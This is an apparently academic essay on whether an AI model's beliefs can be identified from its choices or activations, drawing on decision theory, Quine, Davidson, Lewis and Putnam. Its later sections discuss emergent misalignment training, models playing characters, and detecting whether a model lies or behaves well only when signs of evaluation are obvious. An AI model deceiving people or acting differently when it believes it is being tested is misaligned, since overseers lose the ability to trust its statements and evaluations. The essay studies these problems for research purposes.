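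In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) argues that the ambiguity matters because people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. For example, an investor asks an expert about house prices to decide what to buy, not to predict what the expert will buy. Tsakas is replying to some theorists who consider the ambiguity harmless because either description predicts the same bets. Researchers who want to learn what a model knows are in the same position as the investor.

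Tsakas proposes a way around the problem. A woman thinks that her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering, and money would be worth more to her if he did, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal her credence. Suppose he joins a drug trial, and she knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he received. The observer can offer her some bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets, money has a single value to her, so that value cancels out.

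Suppose she thinks that the drug would raise his chances to 30%. Her bets will then show a credence of 25% that he had the placebo if he recovers, and 56.25% if he doesn't. If r is her overall credence that he recovers in the trial, these must average to the known 50%:

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.2.

Her credence that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 10%, her credence in his recovery without the drug. The method assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and has no stake in the treatment itself, but the observer can choose a trial or a piece of evidence for which these assumptions are plausible.

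### When the agent ranks propositions

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't separate states from consequences. Their agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome their being true. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is an average weighted by probability:

des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Here even an agent that satisfies every axiom generally has more than one probability function. Given one pair of functions, P and des, we can define another by choosing four numbers a, b, c and d:

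P′(X) = P(X)(c·des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d).

The numbers must satisfy ad − bc > 0. The quantity c·des(X) + d must be positive for every X with positive probability, and it must equal 1 when X is the proposition that is always true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Both P′(X) and P′(X)des′(X) still add up over propositions that exclude each other, so the averaging rule holds for the new pair. The ranking also stays the same, because

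des′(X) − des′(Y) = (ad − bc)(des(X) − des(Y)) / [(c·des(X) + d)(c·des(Y) + d)],

which has the same sign as des(X) − des(Y).

For example, let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, and suppose that no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less.

| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Dry | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The agent's preferences therefore don't settle whether it thinks rain is more likely than dry weather. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that, in this theory, two probability functions that order all propositions alike must be the same function, so if the preferences allow two functions, they also allow two orderings.

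The ambiguity is smaller than in the betting example. If we set the desirability of the always-true proposition to 0, then d = 1 and the new probabilities depend only on c. A comment on the forum post *subjective naturalism in decision theory savage vs jeffrey* mentions that unbounded utility would restore uniqueness. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any value of c except 0 would make some probability negative, so c must be 0. Even with bounded utility, P′(X) = P(X) for any proposition whose desirability equals that of the always-true one, so the preferences determine the agent's credence in matters it is neutral about, like Ramsey's coin.

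### When the agent may also be irrational

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that these theorems assume the theorist already knows the agent's preferences, whereas an observer sees only its behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy (an action for every situation). They list false beliefs among the reasons people act irrationally, so a mistaken belief would be part of the planner. The observer knows the whole policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

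For any reward function, some planner fits the policy π, such as the one that produces π whatever the reward. Simplicity is not enough to identify the true pair of planner and reward function, because several simple pairs that nobody would accept also fit.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for every action | Follow π whatever the reward |
| 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
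| −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | For any reward, do what the true planner would do for its opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for π once a little code is added to apply the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The first three pairs in the table can be built from π with a little extra code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The true pair probably needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine.

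This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. But the fourth pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity then can't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that tries to avoid it and gets everything backwards. More observation won't help, since the observer already knows the entire policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumptions about what the agent values or how it errs.

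### Recovering a causal model from a capable agent

If the observer knows the goal and the agent is good at achieving it, behaviour can reveal a great deal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an observer can then recover the probabilities and causal relations of all the variables that influence the agent's utility. The theorem has four main conditions:

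- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. Most prediction tasks meet this condition, but most control tasks don't.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions on the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing its value.

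The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The proof works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to take an umbrella and scores 1 if it has one in the rain or none in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. To find the probability r of rain when air pressure is low, an observer tells the agent that a machine will set the pressure to low with probability q and will otherwise prevent rain. Taking the umbrella then has an expected score of qr, and leaving it has an expected score of 1 − qr. The agent should switch when these are equal, at q = 1/(2r). If it switches at q = 0.625, then r = 0.8.

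A similar experiment with high pressure might give r = 0.2, which would show that pressure affects rain. If the overall probability of rain is 0.56, then pressure must be low 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The observer has learned all this from a single yes-or-no decision. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

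The theorem recovers the true causal model, because an agent without that information could not have performed so well. It therefore applies only to agents whose model of the world is correct, at least for what matters to their goal. The switching point would still be informative about a mistaken agent that maximises expected utility given its beliefs. An agent that thought r was 0.6 would switch at q = 0.83, and the observer would correctly infer a credence of 0.6. But the observer would have to assume that the agent is rational, whereas for the theorem it is enough to check that the agent succeeds.

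An agent may not need such a model to perform well on a narrower range of tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal myopic agent, which considers only immediate results, does not need to learn how its actions change the world.

### What one environment leaves open

Observers rarely see an agent under every possible shift. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what they can infer from fewer environments. The paper assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where they observe it.

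In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure. The hospital then plans to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows how many of five typical patients would do well under each of two models the AI might have.

| | The two with naturally healthy blood pressure | The other three, first model | The other three, second model | Total, first model | Total, second model |
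|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both models predict exactly what the hospital has observed, because nobody has yet seen the other three patients with healthy blood pressure. But an AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's expected advantage for B over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without the observations, the range would be −1 to 1, so they narrow it but don't determine which treatment the AI would prefer.

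Data from more environments can narrow the range further. But if the agent knows only that part of the environment has changed, not how, its past behaviour places no limit on its preferences. The same is true if the observer has no information about how the agent's goal relates to the measured outcome. If the AI counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who look healthy by the hospital's measure, B's advantage is guaranteed to lie between −0.64 and 0.82.

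Some beliefs can't be recovered from behaviour even when the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues consider what an agent believes would have happened to a person if they had belonged to a different group, such as a different race or gender. For any decision, the possible difference in expected utility covers a range of width 1 that includes 0, whatever the agent has done. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

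### What a known goal adds to a readout

A researcher with access to activations can compare a candidate readout with the credences that an agent's choices imply. In the rain example, the choices depend on the odds of rain multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. Taking logs gives a sum:

log(credence in rain / credence in dry) + log(weight if rain / weight if dry).

This is the same problem as estimating a and b from data that depend only on a + b. Both agents have a sum of zero. If the researcher knows that the system maximises a score in which rain and dry weather count equally, the second term is zero, so the choices imply a credence of 0.5 and a readout of 0.25 is wrong. If the goal is unknown, someone could defend that readout by claiming that the system cares three times as much about prizes in the rain.

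Looking inside the network might separate the belief from the value. If one internal variable changes with the weather forecast and another changes with the prizes, it is natural to call the first a belief and the second a value. This assumes that evidence changes beliefs but not values. It also determines the belief only up to a constant, because choices depend on the sum of the two variables, and moving part of that sum from one to the other changes no choice. One task with a known goal would determine the constant, and the researcher could then use the credence to work out the weights in other tasks, provided that the belief stays the same. But the network might store only the sum, and then no readout of the activations could separate the two.

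If we know a system's goal, its choices can rule out the possibility that a representation is just an unused copy of a fact, but not that it represents an expert's opinion that the system acts on. The same is true of editing the system's activations.

### Do a language model's answers count as choices?

In Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example, the agent's answer counts as a choice, but the agent's payoff depends on the engineer's verdict. The answer therefore reveals what the agent expects the engineer to say, which may differ from what the agent thinks of the code.

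Training to predict text provides a more precisely known goal. The standard score for a prediction is the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model's credence in each token y is r(y), its expected score, Σ r(y) log p(y), is highest when p(y) = r(y). A model that maximised this score would therefore output its credences about the next token. But it could be 90% confident that "Yes" comes next without being 90% confident that the statement in question is true.

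Asking a chatbot which of two bets it would take doesn't solve this problem, because the chatbot never receives the prize. Its reply is just another answer, and may only be what a person would say. The replies also have to be consistent, though they need not rank every pair of bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to rank every pair without breaking rules such as transitivity. But if the chatbot's preference between two bets reverses when the researcher lists them in a different order, no single pair of probability and utility functions will fit all its replies.

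A model that acts as an agent comes closer to what the theorems require. Suppose a coding agent loses 1 point for running a test that is certain to find any fault, and 20 points for missing a fault. If it maximises its score, it will run the test whenever its credence in a fault is above 5%, and a researcher could measure that credence by varying the penalty for testing. But training may also have taught the agent to value looking careful. If looking careful is worth 0.8 points to it, it will test at any credence above 1%, and the researcher will overestimate its credence.

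## Is there one fact about what a model believes?

Researchers can fail to identify a model's belief for two reasons. There may be a fact about what the model believes that their evidence doesn't reveal, or several accounts of its beliefs may be equally correct, with no further fact to find. More evidence could help only in the first case. Philosophers worked on this distinction long before language models existed, by asking what makes it true that a person means or believes one thing rather than another.

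### Translation from scratch

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, this evidence supports "rabbit" no better than "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is present, so is the other.

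Pointing to an ear and then a foot, and asking whether they are the same gavagai, would not settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because the translator must also translate "the same". If the speaker says yes, the two words could mean "rabbit" and "the same as", or "rabbit part" and "part of the same animal as", since changing the translation of one word makes up for changing the other.

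Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He assumed that physical facts settle every fact about meaning, and that the only relevant physical facts concern observable behaviour. Someone studying a network can reject the second assumption, because facts about its weights and activations are also relevant physical facts. The first assumption then helps to distinguish ignorance of what a model believes from the absence of any fact about it. We are merely ignorant if two assignments of belief predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run. But if they fit the network's whole computation, its training and its surroundings equally well, then on Quine's view no further fact could make one of them right.

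Quine thought that the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts was the less serious kind of indeterminacy. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), as quoted by the reference site EncycloSearch, he wrote that the controversial thesis concerns whole sentences. Two translations may differ on what a sentence means and compensate in how they translate other sentences. Indeterminacy about whole sentences is also the greater problem for a truth readout, which doesn't need to distinguish "there is a rabbit" from "there is an undetached rabbit part" because they are true on the same occasions.

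### Charity and rationality

Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Suppose someone says "The river is blick" whenever the river is flowing. The speaker may mean "flowing" and be right every time, or mean "frozen" and be wrong every time. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. Under this principle, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, at least about obvious matters, and so takes "blick" to mean "flowing".

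In 1974, David Lewis posed the problem in a form closer to interpretability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's description of a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact, including what happens inside his head. The task is to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis required that the beliefs and desires make Karl's behaviour reasonable. His version of charity was also different, since he would ascribe to Karl the errors that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

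The two versions can disagree about a language model. Suppose a herbal remedy doesn't work, but most of the model's training text says it does, and two readouts differ only on this question. Davidson's version of charity favours the readout that returns "doesn't work", because it makes the model right more often. Lewis's version favours the one that returns "works", because that is what we would have concluded from the same text.

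Neither version separates the model's belief from that of a well-informed observer who has read the same material. Assuming the model is rational helps when attributing the observer's opinion to it would make its behavior irrational. But the same behavior can still be rational under different credences if the agent's values also differ, as in the bets on rain. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would always remain.

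### A permutation that changes no truth value

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s and 1980s that one can change what every word refers to without changing the truth of any sentence. For example, a world might contain only a river, a bridge and a lake. The river and the lake are frozen, and the bridge is closed and crosses the river. We can reinterpret "river" to refer to the bridge, "bridge" to the lake, and "lake" to the river, and make the same substitutions in what "frozen", "closed" and "crosses" apply to.

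| Word | Usual reference | Permuted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the river" | the river | the bridge |
| "the bridge" | the bridge | the lake |
| "the lake" | the lake | the river |
| "is frozen" | the river, the lake | the bridge, the river |
| "is closed" | the bridge | the lake |
| "crosses" | the bridge, then the river | the lake, then the bridge |

"The river is frozen" is still true, because "the river" now refers to the bridge, which is one of the things that "is frozen" now applies to. "The bridge is frozen" is still false, because "the bridge" refers to the lake, which is not one of them. In general, if π is the permutation, then

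x belongs to F exactly when π(x) belongs to π(F).

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do sentences that combine them with "and" or "not". Sentences with "something" and "everything" keep theirs too, because π replaces each thing with exactly one other and leaves nothing out.

Iseda's *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (1997) gives a similar model with three words and five things, simplified from the appendix to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History*. Putnam's full version applies a permutation in every possible situation, so sentences would also keep their truth values if the lake thawed. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries. Putnam used this conclusion, which he didn't accept, to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that, as he put it in *Realism and Reason*, the world is independent of any particular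 representation we have of it.

The permutation adds no candidate truth readouts to a search for beliefs. A truth readout takes the activations for a sentence and returns a truth value, and every permuted scheme gives that sentence the same truth value. The permutation does affect the further claim that the state we have found is a belief about rivers. By contrast, the many valuations that logic allows disagree about which sentences are true, so each corresponds to a different readout.

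Quine and Davidson used the same kind of permutation to argue that reference is indeterminate. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) sets out their reasoning in two steps: the way people use language fits many different reference relations, and nothing except use determines reference. To avoid their conclusion, one has to find something besides use that determines reference.

### Structure and naturalness

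An older objection applies to structure in general. Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what the things or relations are like. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that such knowledge is almost empty. For example, listing any four pebbles in any order defines a relation that puts them in sequence. If we know only that such a relation exists, all we know is that there are at least four pebbles.

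The claim that a network contains some state that obeys the laws of logic is true of any network that gives every sentence different activations. For any coherent set of truth values, some function of those activations returns them. The claim would therefore be true even of a network with random weights.

A structural theory can imply more than how many things exist. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists the view that Newman showed otherwise among common misunderstandings. A Ramsey sentence replaces a theory's theoretical terms with "there are some properties such that", but it keeps the terms for what we can observe, so the theory must still get the observations right. We can improve the claim about the network in the same way, by connecting it to inputs and outputs, which gives it content that extra logical laws could not. For example, we could claim that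 some state obeys logic, changes when the network reads a weather report, and affects whether it tells people to cross the river, which is a test a random network would fail.

Lewis answered Putnam in 1984, in *Putnam's Paradox*, by adding a constraint from outside language. Some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that they mark real similarities between things. If two interpretations make the same sentences true, the better one assigns more natural properties to the words. Being frozen, for example, is more natural than the property that the permutation assigns to "is frozen". Lewis's constraint applies to the properties themselves, whatever our theory says about naturalness, so Putnam can't avoid it by reinterpreting the word "natural".

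To use this reply, a researcher has to decide what makes a readout natural. One criterion could be that it accounts for a large share of the variance, although that share can differ between models with identical predictions. Other criteria could be linear readability, which such models share, or use by later layers.

All three standards of naturalness would exclude most of the arbitrary functions behind Newman's objection, which are the least plausible candidates for a model's beliefs. But none clearly excludes the user's opinion, which a network could represent as simply as its own belief and use as often.

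### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs to find. Emily Bender and colleagues in 2021, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan in 2022, argued that a language model only predicts which words come next, and so does not need to track what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. In the same way, tracking what is true may help a model predict text.

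This reply shows that models could have beliefs, though Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that they do. They cite work on evolution that describes environments in which an organism does better by acting without learning first. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and suggest finding out which latent variables a model uses to predict text. But they add that answering the question also requires an account of what would make such a variable capable of being true or false, which no experiment can settle alone.

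Other philosophers disagree about what a belief requires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which store sentences in a memory and plan with them. On Jerry Fodor's theory, a belief is roughly a stored representation with the right causal role. These agents seem to have beliefs in that sense, because the stored sentences affect what they do. A psychofunctionalist, who takes the required role from the scientific psychology of humans, may say that they don't, even if both sides agree on every fact about how the agents work.

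Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they come from certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the river froze would not literally be saying that it did. That alone would not show that the model's activations don't represent the river. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), traces such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition.

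### Four criteria and a fictional physician

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where people know the answer and have good reason to expect the model to know it.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic or probability, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
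- Uniformity: the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model uses the representation as one would use a belief, to help determine its output.

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's charity, but thought reasonableness would be much harder to test. The uniformity requirement is openly pragmatic, because a representation that needs a new decoder for every subject would be of little use to us. Better methods could therefore make a representation count as more uniform without any change in the network.

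They had found in their earlier experiments that accuracy or coherence alone was too weak. The four requirements together are much stronger. For example, the requirement of use would exclude a copy of a fact that the model doesn't use.

But the beliefs of a simulated character could meet all four. Suppose the prompt tells a model to play an experienced physician. The physician knows the obvious facts that a researcher would use to test accuracy, and has consistent opinions. If the network has a general way of representing what the current character believes, one decoder could work for medicine, geography and arithmetic. The physician's opinions also affect what the model says while it plays the role, perhaps more than anything it represents separately from the role. A readout of the physician's beliefs could therefore score as well as a readout of the model's own.

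Herrmann and Levinstein's account of when a representation is belief-like allows more than one representation in a network to qualify. A fifth requirement, that beliefs be stable over time, might help narrow the candidates. They discuss this requirement but leave it open, partly because it is unclear how much stability to demand of a system whose weights change in training and whose prompts supply new information. If the researcher replaced the physician with a lawyer, a readout of the character's beliefs might change in many places, while a readout that is independent of the role should change only where the new prompt contains relevant evidence.

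### Belief, supposition and the grounds for ascribing them

Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositional attitudes, states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Finding that the concept of a war, or even the whole proposition that a war has begun, is active in a system does not show whether the system believes the proposition, wants it to be true or merely supposes it. The long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For example, the log might record that a chess program has a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen will win.

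Chalmers allows these attitudes to be more general than human ones. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, even if it has no mind. Researchers can study such generalised attitudes without first deciding whether a system has genuine mental states. He also thinks that "belief" may cover several notions, which would make some disputes about which systems really believe things partly about words.

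There are two main grounds for saying what a state represents. One is information, or what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. The other is use, or what the state makes the system do. Most probes rely on information, and interventions test use. According to Chalmers, most philosophers think neither is enough alone, and theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate.

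Chalmers's distinctions reveal two difficulties for reading beliefs from activations. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a network, such inactive beliefs would be in the weights, so a readout of activations could find only the judgements the network is making at the time. The content of a belief may also depend on a system's surroundings. In an example of Putnam's, a planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, and its inhabitants call it "water". If their beliefs are about that liquid and ours are about water, two identical networks in different surroundings could have different beliefs. Chalmers's remedies include giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings and limiting the content to what the internal states determine.

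Supposition may be the hardest attitude to separate from belief. When a model is asked what would happen if the river froze, it may represent the river as frozen, infer that the bridge is closed, and use both in its answer. While the model answers, the supposition plays much the same role as a belief. A readout of what is true under the current supposition would be coherent, would pick up information the model uses, and would be accurate whenever the supposition was true. A model playing a character could be making the same kind of supposition for longer.

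### One believer or many?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model's truth representation changes with its role. They induced 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, in Llama 3.3 70B and scored false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1.

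Prompting made the model identify itself as the character every time, but had little effect on its representation of truth. The table compares three kinds of further training. In the behavioural tests, the researchers attributed a false claim to the model, then challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
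|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Deeper character training teaches the model a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on descriptions of itself in that role. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses different statements, and its truth score covers only the statements about historical atrocities.

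These results support the idea that a model can play a character and keep a separate record of what is true. But the separation was incomplete. For all 15 characters, with both prompting and training on answers, statements the character would have accepted scored higher than similar false statements it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something like coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. And finding one readout that is mostly unaffected by the character doesn't rule out another that depends on it.

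We can tell which beliefs are a human actor's own because they guide what the actor does after the play. Shanahan's role-play view is a reason to doubt that a language model has anything comparable. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) sets out this view, in which the helpful assistant is just the default character. On this view, the model keeps a distribution over characters that fit the text so far and doesn't settle on one at any point in the conversation.

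Suppose the distribution gives a weight of 0.7 to a character who would say that the river froze with probability 0.9, and 0.3 to one who would say so with probability 0.2. The model's probability of saying it is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

A readout of 0.69 might predict the model's answers well, even though neither character has that credence. If a user regenerates the answer, the new one may come from a different character.

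One could instead treat a character as the believer. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) contrasts illusionism, the view that characters don't exist, with realism, the view that they exist and have beliefs that persist through a conversation. Its minimal claim is that we can make sense of characters as having minds, so it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs".

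*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. The distinction matters if we want to know whether the system has a mind. A researcher who wants to predict the system's behaviour may be able to leave that question open, but still has to choose which entity has the quasi-beliefs. Many conversations may mean many believers, each with its own answer to the same question.

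On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in the ways typical of someone who believes it. A person may have some of these dispositions and lack others, which he calls in-between believing. Chalmers suggests treating models whose verdicts depend on the prompt in a similar way. The model with deeper character training would be a good example, since it defended the character's claims 62% of the time. We could then report a model's dispositions without assuming that one internal record of "yes" or "no" lies behind them. An internal readout would be useful evidence about the dispositions, but it wouldn't itself be the belief.

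### When would indeterminacy matter?

Indeterminacy need not matter if every admissible assignment gives the same answer to the questions people ask. Putnam's permutations are the clearest example, because they all give every sentence the same truth value. Someone deciding whether to walk across a frozen river therefore doesn't need to rule out the assignment on which "river" refers to the bridge.

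Assignments that differ over whole sentences are less likely to agree. Suppose three readouts meet every accepted requirement and give the same answer to 940 of 1,000 questions. A researcher can find this out without labels by running all three. For the 940, the choice of readout makes no difference, although all three could still be wrong. For the other 60, the researcher should report the disagreement, because the requirements give no reason to choose one readout over another. With a large family of probes, the researcher could search for the highest and lowest scores any of them gives to a question.

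The 60 disagreements are unlikely to be a random sample. They will probably include the cases in which the user is mistaken or a character has reasons to mislead, and those cases are often why the researcher wanted a readout. Agreement on the other 940 is therefore poor evidence that the indeterminacy is harmless.

Whether there is one fact about what a model believes also matters more for some purposes than for others. To find out whether the ice will hold, a person can use any readout that is accurate about ice, no matter whose belief it represents. But finding out whether the model lied requires comparing its statement with what it believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this comparison is difficult because changing the prompt may change the model's belief, lead it to play a role or give it a reason to mislead. If one admissible account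 of the model's beliefs made its statement sincere and another made it a lie, there would be no single correct answer to whether it lied.

Some safety questions don't require that verdict. *Difficulties* describes two tests that don't depend on the model's beliefs. One detects false statements, and the other checks whether the model behaves differently when signs of evaluation are more obvious. A developer could refuse to deploy a model that behaves well only when those signs are obvious, even if nobody could say what it believed.
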